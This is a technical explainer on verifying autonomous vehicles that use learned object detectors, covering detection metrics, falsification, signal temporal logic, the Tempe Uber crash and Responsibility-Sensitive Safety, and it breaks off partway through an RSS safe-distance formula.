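# Verifying Autonomous Vehicles That Rely on Learned Object Detection

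## The braking system, its detector and what verification asks

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use a perception component to turn sensor data into statements about their surroundings. In most of them, this component now relies on neural networks, which are functions with thousands to millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by training the network on labelled examples rather than by writing rules. In formal verification, hardware and software engineers state mathematically what a system must do, then prove, usually with a computer's help, that the system does it. Chip makers and aircraft manufacturers already rely on such proofs. They are hard to apply to a car that uses neural networks, because the network contains no readable rules that a proof could use and because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian.

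Automatic emergency braking detects obstacles ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is likely. It is a convenient example because it is small enough to describe completely, yet has most of the features that make autonomous vehicles hard to verify.

### Once round the loop

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, built such a system in simulation. A camera records the road ahead and passes each image to a neural network, which detects whether there is a vehicle in front. A radar measures the distance to the obstacle, but only within 30 metres, so beyond that range the network is the only source of warning. The controller, an ordinary program, receives the car's speed, the obstacle's speed, the distance and the network's output. From these it computes the time until a collision and selects one of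 four modes. In safe mode it does nothing. In warning mode the driver should brake. If the driver does not, the system enters braking mode and slows the car itself. When a crash has become unavoidable, it enters collision mitigation mode and brakes fully to limit the damage. The controller's command acts on the car, and the next image shows the obstacle from a new distance.

That last step creates a closed loop, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. It also means that the timing of an error can matter. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles an hour, about 11 metres a second, with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. At that speed, it would hit the vehicle in 3.6 seconds. If the network misses the vehicle, the controller gets no sign of it until the radar detects it at 30 metres, with 2.7 seconds left. The error delays detection by 0.9 seconds, and whether that delay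 matters depends on the brakes and the controller, not on the network.

Dreossi and colleagues also built a version without radar in a driving simulator. It brakes whenever a network detects a cow in the camera image, and it has no backup if the network fails. A fully self-driving car has more stages. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual sequence, in which perception estimates where the car is relative to obstacles, a path planner produces a short-term plan, and a tracking controller converts the plan into steering, accelerator and brake commands.

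Engineers call systems like these heterogeneous because their parts are described by different kinds of mathematics. The network is a learned function of pixels, the controller is a program that switches between a few modes, and the vehicle's speed and position change continuously under physical laws. A model that combines discrete switches with continuous motion is called a hybrid system, and tools that analyse only programs or only continuous motion do not cover it. Verification must also account for the learned network.

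### How a detector finds a car

The network in the first braking model is a classifier, which assigns one label to the whole image. A detector draws a box around each object and labels its class, so the rest of the system can distinguish a car in the lane from one at the kerb. *SqueezeDet* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2016) presents such a detector, designed for the small, low-power processors that suit a car.

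The image, 1242 by 375 pixels, first goes through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The stack outputs a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers about one patch of the image.

A final convolutional layer turns the grid into candidate boxes. Every cell has nine anchors, which are reference boxes of preset shapes, and for each anchor the layer outputs eight numbers. Four of them move and stretch the anchor. If the anchor has its centre at (x̂, ŷ), width ŵ and height ĥ, and the layer outputs δx, δy, δw and δh, then the predicted box is

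x = x̂ + ŵ·δx,  y = ŷ + ĥ·δy,  w = ŵ·exp(δw),  h = ĥ·exp(δh).

The exponential keeps widths and heights positive. The fifth number is a confidence score, which training pushes towards the product of the probability that the box holds an object and how well the box overlaps that object. The other three are the probabilities of car, cyclist and pedestrian, given that the box holds an object. The box's final score is its confidence times the largest of these three probabilities.

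SqueezeDet produces 15,048 boxes for one image, nearly all of them useless. It keeps the 64 with the highest confidence and then filters out duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which takes the best box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and moves on to the next best remaining box. The cut to 64 comes first because the work of comparing boxes grows with the square of their number. With all the boxes available, 91% of the real objects had a matching candidate; with 64, Wu and colleagues report only that the share is above 80%. The cut can therefore remove some road users before the duplicate filter runs.

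The network took up 7.9 megabytes and processed 57.2 images a second on a desktop graphics card, nearly twice the standard camera rate of 30. Wu and colleagues tested it on KITTI, a set of road images recorded from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe. Its mean average precision was 76.7%. At the middle difficulty level, its average precision was 84.7% for cars and 68.3% for pedestrians. The researchers trained it on a random half of KITTI's labelled training images and tested it on the other half, which is an easier test than new roads in another city would be. The errors they show include a car reflected in a window, a cyclist with the wrong label, and a car the detector missed because other cars partly hid it.

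Detectors have changed since then. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes detection transformers, which predict a fixed set of boxes directly and need no duplicate filter, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists several versions of them that are fast enough for real-time use. Driving systems have also moved beyond boxes in a single image. The survey by Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility*, covers networks that merge data from cameras and laser scanners into one map seen from above, or that label the three-dimensional space around the car as free or occupied. These changes have a limited effect on verification methods like that of Dreossi and colleagues, which only require the ability to run the network on chosen images.

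### How benchmarks score a detector

A score such as 76.7% depends on a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels high, and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 4,000 square pixels and cover 6,000 in total, so their intersection over union is 0.67. KITTI's rules, in *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, require 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. If the object were a car, the shifted box would fail and count as both a false report and a missed car.

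Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes each match a car, and the third and fifth match nothing.

| Boxes kept | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
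| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |

The user's confidence threshold determines which row describes the detector in use. Average precision does not depend on this threshold because it averages precision over all levels of recall. The precision used at each level is the best available at that level or a higher one. Here it is 100% up to a recall of 50%, 75% from there up to a recall of 75%, and zero beyond that because the detector never finds the fourth car. The average is 0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 75%, or about 69%. KITTI averaged precision over 11 recall levels until October 2019 and has used 40 since.

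Mean average precision is the mean of several average precision scores, which for SqueezeDet cover three classes and three difficulty levels. KITTI sets the levels by how tall the object is in the image, how much of it other things hide and how much the image edge cuts off. The moderate level, for instance, includes objects that are at least 25 pixels tall and at most partly hidden. In March 2026, the best moderate score for cars on the leaderboard was 98.06%. This isn't directly comparable with SqueezeDet's 84.7%, which was computed on different test images and at different recall levels. Several of the top entries also combine images with laser data.

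By this measure, detecting cars on KITTI is nearly solved, but the measure doesn't account for braking, speed or the distance to the car in front.

### Proof, falsification and testing

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), start from the form that verification problems take everywhere else. There are three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a requirement φ. The question is whether S, running together with E, satisfies φ, which one can write as

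S ∥ E ⊨ φ.

A verification tool outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run in which φ fails. For the braking system, S contains the camera, the detector, the controller and the vehicle, and E contains the road, the other people and vehicles on it, and the driver. Dreossi and colleagues give an example of φ: the distance to the obstacle always stays above 5 metres. They write such conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time.

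The requirement concerns the whole vehicle because it can then be stated as a minimum distance, which is easy to write down. A requirement on the detector alone would need a formal definition of each type of road user, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to provide.

The verification question is hard to answer because the camera can produce so many different images. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits, and the camera delivers a stream of them.

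A proof has to cover all behaviours of the model. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, say that every formal method should be sound, meaning that whatever the tool establishes must be true of the program's actual executions. Model checking, for example, achieves this by exploring every state of a finite model. But a theorem of computability rules out any tool that decides correctness for every program. Each tool therefore needs human help, handles only some programs, sometimes rejects a correct program, or sometimes never finishes. The proof also holds only for the model, so if the model of the camera leaves out low sun, the proof doesn't cover that condition.

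Falsification uses a simulator to search for a starting state and a sequence of inputs that make the run violate φ. One such run shows that the simulated system can violate φ, though whether the real car would do the same needs a separate check. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the system satisfies φ. Dreossi and colleagues chose this weaker aim over proof because their models include strongly nonlinear motion and components whose insides they cannot inspect. They write that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for such models. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry add that even for linear hybrid systems, a comparatively simple class, no algorithm can always decide whether the system will reach a given state.

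Some methods, such as bounded model checking, fall between the two. Bounded model checking examines all runs up to a fixed length. Urban and Miné note that it can find early errors but cannot rule out later ones.

Ordinary testing also runs the system and observes the result, but someone chooses the cases beforehand. Tuncali and colleagues mention scenarios from accident reports and from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. They consider such tests necessary before deployment but of little help in finding faults early in a design. A falsification tool typically scores each run against the formal requirement and uses the score to select the next run. The two approaches overlap, and Tuncali and colleagues combine a systematic list of test cases with this kind of search. Passing either kind of test is evidence about the cases that were run, but it is never a proof, however many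 cases there were.

### The five challenges of Verified AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry give the name Verified AI to the goal of AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. Their paper first appeared in 2016, and its 2020 text lists five challenges:

1. Environment modelling: designers cannot list in advance everything on the road that may affect the car, and they know even less about how the people there will behave.
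2. Formal specification: perception tasks resist exact definition, and machine learning usually has labelled data or a numerical objective where verification needs a precise condition.
3. Modelling learning systems: a network has a vast input space and up to millions of parameters, some systems go on changing as they meet new data, and a network's correctness often has meaning only in the context of the system around it.
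4. Scalable design and verification: engineers need better algorithms for generating training data, for checking numerical requirements as well as yes-or-no ones, and for assembling a proof about the whole from proofs about the parts.
5. Correct-by-construction design: ideally the design process itself would ensure that the system meets its requirement, but no such process yet exists for systems that combine learned and conventional parts.

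These problems are not equally tractable. Faster computers and better algorithms help with the fourth, but no amount of computing will reveal which road users the environment model has left out. For the second, the authors propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle first, then deriving the constraints that the detector's inputs and outputs must satisfy. Those constraints can be partial and need not be human-readable. On the fifth, they expect a full proof of correct operation to be difficult or impossible without restrictive assumptions about the environment. They therefore want cars to check those assumptions while driving and to have a safe fallback for when one fails.

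## Why detection accuracy does not show that collisions are avoided

A benchmark score averages over thousands of separate images and counts every labelled object of a class equally. But a collision happens within seconds on a single drive, and whether it happens depends on which object the detector missed, for how long, and what the car did in the meantime. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that engineers judge perception by accuracy, precision and recall, although the link between these figures and the requirements on the whole system is "not well understood".

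### Some errors matter far more than others

Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this example and rates each error by the braking involved. A missed object is rated by the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. A phantom, meaning a reported object that does not exist, is rated by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. The paper tests three detection and tracking systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error.

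The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because their filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the recording car's path. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) makes a similar point about images altered slightly to fool a network, and some misclassifications in the simulated braking study also did no harm.

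The direction of an error matters too. If a detector places a truck one metre too near, the car stops a metre early, but if it places the truck one metre too far away, the planner treats a metre of truck as free road. Both predicted boxes can have the same intersection over union. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a score that multiplies the share of the real object that the predicted box covers, as seen from the car, by a distance ratio. The ratio equals 1 if the near side of the box is no farther away than the near side of the object, and is below 1 otherwise.

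Errors differ so much that the ranking of two detectors can depend on which objects are counted. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) tuned one pre-trained detector in two ways in CARLA, a driving simulator. They rewarded one version for accurate boxes and the other for how well the simulated car kept four rules, which covered collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. They tested both on a new map in clear weather. On objects that played no part in the rules, the version tuned for accuracy did better, with 66% correct against 58%. On objects ahead in the car's own lane, it did worse, with 54% correct against 84%, and the car's total violation score was higher, at 106 against 76. A test set consisting mostly of objects irrelevant to the rules would therefore have favoured the detector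 with the higher violation score.

### Ten frames to find an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, and can brake at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It covers 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres during the delay and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, so it needs 29 metres to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 50 metres, the car can travel another 21 metres before it must start to react. That takes about a second, during which a camera running at ten frames a second records ten frames. The car can stop in time only if the detector finds the obstacle in at least one of them.

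Suppose also that the detector's recall for such obstacles is 0.9. The chance that it misses all ten frames depends on how its misses are distributed across frames.

| How misses occur | Calculation | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.1¹⁰ | 1 in 10 billion |
| A miss is followed by another with probability 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9⁹ | 0.039, or about 1 in 26 |
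| The detector finds a given obstacle always or never | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |

The recall is 0.9 in every row. A test on unconnected images gives the same result for every row, because it does not include the same obstacle a tenth of a second later.

Independent misses are the least plausible case. Consecutive frames are nearly identical and a trained network is a fixed function, so whatever made it miss an obstacle in one frame, such as an odd shape or glare, is usually still there in the next. Kaul and colleagues show a case from Argoverse 2 in which BEVFusion, a system that combines laser and camera data, predicted no box that matched a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Argoverse 2 has ten labelled frames a second, so that is about 160 misses in a row. BEVFusion's recall for cars on this data was 56%, so if its misses were independent, the chance of such a run would be around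 10⁻⁵⁷. However, Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed when no predicted box has its centre within 2 metres of the true centre, so some of their misses may be badly placed boxes that a planner could still have used.

Most driving systems put a tracker after the detector to link detections of the same object from frame to frame. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) notes that a tracker can bridge a single missed frame if it is already tracking the object. It doesn't help with an obstacle that the detector has not yet reported, and it can delay the car's reaction. In the driving system that Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, the planner received an object only after four consecutive frames of tracking. Such a rule filters out false detections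 that last only a frame or two. But if the car in the example needs four detections in a row before it reacts, the chance that ten frames contain no such run is about 4%, even if misses are independent, compared with 1 in 10 billion when a single detection is enough.

### Scenes that are not in the test set

In all three miss patterns, recall on the road is assumed to be the same as recall in the test, but it may differ. SqueezeDet, for instance, does much worse on scenes that a program generates to make it fail than on its KITTI test images. Weather alone can have a large effect. Fan and colleagues trained both of their detectors in clear conditions and then added fog. At a medium fog setting, the version tuned for accuracy correctly identified only 25% of relevant objects, down from 54%, and the car's collision score rose from 43 to 304. The version tuned on the driving rules also got worse,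 but its collision score rose only from 25 to 47.

A larger and more varied test set would narrow this gap, but a recording would still show only the views along the path that the recording car took. In the 16-second miss, that car slowed down and stopped behind the missed vehicle because BEVFusion was not driving. Kaul and colleagues calculate a moderate peak braking demand of 2.4 m/s² for this miss, but they calculate it along the recorded path. A car that relied on BEVFusion would have kept its speed and come closer. The vehicle would then have filled more of the image, so the system might have found it, but with less distance left to brake. The recording does not show whether the system would have found the vehicle in time to stop.

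For networks that drive the car directly, accuracy on recorded driving can be a poor predictor of how well they drive live. Schreier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in two simulators that found little or no correlation between how accurately such networks predicted recorded driving and how well they drove.

### The Tempe crash

A correct detection prevents a collision only if the rest of the car acts on it soon enough. If the car in the example starts to react half a second too late, it has 19 metres left instead of 29. It travels 4 of those metres before it starts braking and brakes over the other 15, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 15), or about 12.6 metres per second.

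On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, the car, a modified Volvo with laser, radar and camera sensors, approached at 45 miles an hour, almost exactly the speed in the example. The driving system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At 20 metres a second, the car was then about 112 metres away from her, nearly four times the distance that the example car needs to stop.

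The system classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path, and it did not slow down for her. The system used the labels to predict where an object would go. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that the repeated label changes left the system unable to predict her path. Fortune (2019) also quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

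The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was at most 24 metres away. By then braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator instead, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. By the figures in the example, full braking over those 24 metres would have reduced the impact speed to about 9 metres a second, or 20 miles an hour. The Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive because it switched off whenever Uber's system was under test.

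A benchmark would have counted the wrong label in each frame as an error. It would not have shown that a change of label could spoil the predicted path, or that the car would not brake for a crash it could no longer avoid. The software was not the only cause, and the NTSB also criticises Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its operators. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim, but it suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information in time.

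### Braking for nothing

False detections can also cause collisions. An engineer could lower the detector's confidence threshold until it reported almost every object, but the car would then also brake for objects that aren't there. Suppose the example car brakes fully for a false detection while another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car travels 30 metres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the first.

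Phantom detections can persist, just as misses can. One of the systems that Kaul and colleagues tested reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking this called for was modest in any single frame, at most 1.6 m/s², but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s. According to Kaul and colleagues, that is about twice the level at which Euro NCAP counts a false activation.

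The number of phantom cars a system detects is a poor guide to how much braking they cause. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars (36,239) than CenterPoint (40,172). But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and braking for them would have reduced speed by a total of about 60,000 metres a second, compared with 40,000 for CenterPoint's. The order was reversed on Argoverse 2. BEVFusion's total on nuScenes was below 5,000 metres a second, but it missed more cars than the other two systems. Kaul and colleagues ran every system at one confidence threshold, so part of this difference may come from the setting rather than the system.

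Badithela and colleagues show that engineers of safety-critical systems are not always right to favour recall over precision, as they usually do. Their example is a car that must stop when there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead and must not stop when there isn't. A miss breaks the first requirement and a false alarm breaks the second, so the best balance between recall and precision depends on the controller and on both error rates, and calculating it requires a model of the whole system. The 2022 paper by Liao and colleagues gives an extreme example, a detector that places every box directly in front of the car. It would satisfy their safety requirement for detectors but prevent the car from ever moving.

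### How well detection scores predict driving

Several groups have tried to include the planner when scoring detectors. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how much a detector's output would change the driving. This requires running the planner on the same scene with the true objects and again with the detected ones, then comparing the two plans. An error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score. In scenes where this metric and the standard ones differed, people agreed with this metric 79% of the time, but that does not show whether it predicts collisions. A survey, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), argues that the planner's own errors distort the score.

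Schreier and colleagues compared such detection scores with driving performance in simulation. They trained eight types of laser-based detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They ran each detector in the same driving system in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. They calculated how strongly each detection score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation.

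| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Planner-centric: average gap between the two plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Planner-centric: gap between the plans' end points | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes detection score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Plain average precision predicted collisions almost as well as the nuScenes score, and both planner-centric scores did worse. Average precision with nearby objects weighted more heavily predicted collisions best, at 0.96. The study did not include the metric by Philion and colleagues, so it doesn't directly refute that metric, but it is evidence against the assumption that including a planner necessarily makes a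 score better.

The study's design helps explain why these correlations are high. Half of the detectors were only half trained, which widened the spread in quality, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. More importantly, Schreier and colleagues computed the detection scores from the same drives on which they counted the collisions. Each detector was scored on scenes that resulted from its own driving, whereas a benchmark uses recordings of other drives. Schreier and colleagues also warn that they used only one planner and that another might depend on different features of the detections.

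Liao and colleagues reported results in 2026 that are less favourable to average precision. In their earlier closed-loop simulations, average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, compared with 0.81 for the nuScenes score. Averaging the nuScenes score with their own score for coverage and distance raised the correlation to 0.93. They also changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from sensor data, so that errors on the near side of an object counted for more. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although the nuScenes detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A detector can therefore score lower and still lead to safer plans, but Liao and colleagues checked these plans on recorded drives, where no other road user could react to the car.

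*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a planner-aware method with live braking in simulation. The method chooses where to run the detector by working out which hypothetical objects would change the planner's decision. Over 465 runs, it led to significantly less unnecessary hard braking than every other perception method tested. It had 2 collisions that braking could have prevented, while the alternatives had between 5 and 8, but these collisions are too few to distinguish the methods reliably. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes, so better detection would not have helped the braking controller avoid them.

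### What better accuracy does establish

The evidence largely supports the claim that better detectors usually make cars safer. In the study by Schreier and colleagues, cars using detectors with higher average precision had clearly fewer collisions, and *Divide and Merge* (2025) reports that its improvements in perception carried over to planning and lowered collision rates on recorded drives. Scores are also quick to compute. They took Schreier and colleagues about four minutes per detector, while the simulated driving took three days. Average precision is a reasonable first filter for choosing between two detectors that will go into the same car on similar roads.

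A correlation between detection accuracy and driving performance can show which detectors do better than others, but it is much weaker evidence that a car is safe. The correlation would be just as high if every car in the study crashed ten times as often. Further gains in accuracy may also help less than earlier ones. *Divide and Merge* found that better detection did not improve its predictions of where cars would go. One possible reason it gives is that, once a detector is good, most of the remaining gains come from distant or partly hidden objects, whose movements are harder to predict. *EPSM* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) propose safety scores that give more weight to objects the car might hit, but both state that a good score cannot guarantee the vehicle's safety.

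The reply also depends on the rest of the car working. Fan and colleagues explicitly assume that their controller breaks none of the four rules when it has perfect information about its surroundings, so perfect perception would be enough. But Uber's car in Tempe had been tracking the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it registered an imminent collision, and its design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

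## Writing a requirement for the whole vehicle

The 5-metre rule specifies in one line what the whole braking system must do, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for the detector.

### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

A camera image is a grid of numbers, so a formal definition of "pedestrian" would be a condition on those numbers that holds exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. It would have to hold for a child in a raincoat at dusk and for a man whose legs are behind a parked car, but not for a poster of either. Nobody has found such a condition, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of training one. Even a verbal definition has unclear cases, such as the woman in Tempe, who was on foot but pushing a bicycle.

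Engineers use labelled images in place of a definition. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* points out that these images are often the only specification of correct behaviour that a learned component has. They specify very little, because each label gives the right answer for only one image. Labels can also be wrong. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ran an automatic consistency check on KITTI's labels and found mismatches.

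Labels also don't specify which objects a detector is responsible for. Hekmatnejad and colleagues imagine a carmaker ordering a detector from a supplier. The carmaker could require it to classify every object within range of the laser scanner, or every object above a certain size in pixels. Until the two companies agree on this, the researchers write, "any system behavior is acceptable".

### Working back from the car

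*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* proposes deriving a requirement on the detector from one on the closed loop, and the earlier stopping example shows how an engineer can do this. The car travels at 20 metres a second and needs 29 metres to stop, and a stationary obstacle comes into view at 50 metres. Suppose the closed-loop requirement is that the car always stays at least 5 metres from the obstacle. The detector must then report the obstacle before the distance falls to 34 metres, so it has 16 metres of travel, or 0.8 seconds. The requirement on the detector is therefore to report a stationary obstacle in the lane within 0.8 seconds of its coming into view, and the engineer can state this without describing what an obstacle looks like.

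Tuncali and colleagues write a general version of this requirement: a sensor must detect any visible object within a time t₁. A companion requirement limits how long the error in an object's estimated position may stay above a threshold. Working back from the car gives a value for t₁, but only for one speed, one set of brakes and one sight distance. At 25 metres a second the same car needs 44 metres to stop, so the detector must find the object before the car has travelled another metre, which takes about 0.04 seconds. A camera running at ten frames a second might not take a picture in that time. Any derived bound must therefore be stated with its conditions. A bound stated this way is a perception contract, which "Bounding perception errors and modelling the camera" covers.

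The approach still needs the true positions of objects, because the requirement concerns the real distance to the obstacle. If the car calculated that distance from its own detections, it would treat a pedestrian it had missed as empty road and would appear to meet the requirement. A simulator has the true positions because it placed the objects, and Tuncali and colleagues use them to determine whether an object is visible to a sensor and how wrong the estimated position is. On a real road, the positions have to come from another sensor or from people who label the recording. Someone also has to decide whether a plastic bag is an obstacle. But people can measure whether a solid object was within 5 metres of the car, so they can agree on that much more easily than on whether a pattern of pixels shows a pedestrian.

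### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) turns such requirements into formulas that a computer can check against a recorded run. The smallest formula is a predicate, π, which is a comparison such as d ≥ 5, where d is the distance in metres. The grammar builds everything else from predicates:

φ ::= ⊤ | π | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

A formula φ is either "true" (⊤), a predicate, "not φ", "φ₁ or φ₂", or "φ₁ until φ₂" (φ₁ U_I φ₂). The "until" formula holds if φ₂ is true at some moment in the time interval I and φ₁ is true at every moment before that. The other common operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", ◇_I φ, stands for ⊤ U_I φ, and "always", □_I φ, stands for ¬◇_I ¬φ. With no interval, they cover the rest of the run. "And" (∧) and "implies" (⇒) are defined from "or" and "not" in the usual way. Tuncali and colleagues add a "next" operator, which refers to the following sample.

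The minimum distance is then □(d ≥ 5). A requirement to react looks like this, with b as the braking in m/s²:

□(d < 20 ⇒ ◇_[0,1] (b ≥ 4))

Whenever the distance is below 20 metres, braking must reach 4 m/s² within one second.

STL also gives each run a number, the robustness value. Tuncali and colleagues define it for a predicate as the distance to the edge of the region where the predicate is true, with a minus sign outside that region. For a single quantity this is simple subtraction, and the operators combine the results:

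| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | +∞ |
| d ≥ c | d − c |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two values |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| ◇_I φ | the largest value of φ during I |
| □_I φ | the smallest value of φ during I |
| φ₁ U_I φ₂ | for each moment in I, the smaller of φ₂'s value then and φ₁'s lowest value before then; the result is the largest of these |

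For □(d ≥ 5), the calculation is to subtract 5 from each sample and keep the smallest result.

| Distances in metres | After subtracting 5 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 6, 8 | 15, 7, 1, 3 | +1 |
| 20, 12, 4, 8 | 15, 7, −1, 3 | −1 |

The first run meets the requirement and the second violates it. A value of exactly zero could mean either, because a closest distance of 5 metres meets "at least 5" but violates "more than 5". The size of the value is a margin for error, so in the first run every distance could be wrong by up to 1 metre without changing the verdict.

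The robustness value can guide a search for violations. Under a yes-or-no check, a run that came within 40 metres of the obstacle and one that came within 5.1 metres get the same result, which is no help in choosing what to try next. Their robustness values are 35 and 0.1, so the second run is nearly a violation. The search can change that run's conditions slightly, for instance by starting the obstacle a little closer, and keep the change if the value falls. Falsification tools find counterexamples by minimising the robustness value in this way, as "Searching for detection errors that cause collisions" explains.

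The robustness value is a poor measure of harm. Coming within 4 metres of someone gives −1 at both walking pace and motorway speed. The value also depends on units. If a formula joins a distance requirement and a braking requirement with "and", its robustness is the smaller of two margins, one in metres and the other in m/s². The engineer's choice of scale therefore influences which kind of violation the search is steered towards.

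### What a minimum distance leaves out

Dreossi and colleagues use the 5-metre requirement for a car approaching one obstacle, where it works. In ordinary traffic, cars queuing at a red light would violate it. A car could also meet it by staying in an empty car park. Tuncali and colleagues instead count a collision when the gap to an object falls below a small threshold. They write one formula per object to rule out a collision with it, and require all the formulas to hold.

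Tuncali and colleagues handle comfort separately. One formula forbids the car to use more than half its braking force for longer than a set time when a simple prediction shows no collision ahead. It also forbids three releases of the brake in quick succession. This formula catches some of the phantom braking that would score well under a distance requirement. Another formula forbids a collision shortly after a period in which a sensor missed or badly misplaced a visible object. They note that a violation shows that the crash followed the sensor error but doesn't prove that the error caused it.

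The collision requirement also omits fault, which is harder to address. If the simulated road users can move freely, a search tool will find a way for one of them to ram the car. Tuncali and colleagues therefore suggest applying the requirement only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a crash.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such assumptions comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee to avoid every collision, since a car boxed in on all sides cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes a collision. It formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't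 cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes, perhaps more gently. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

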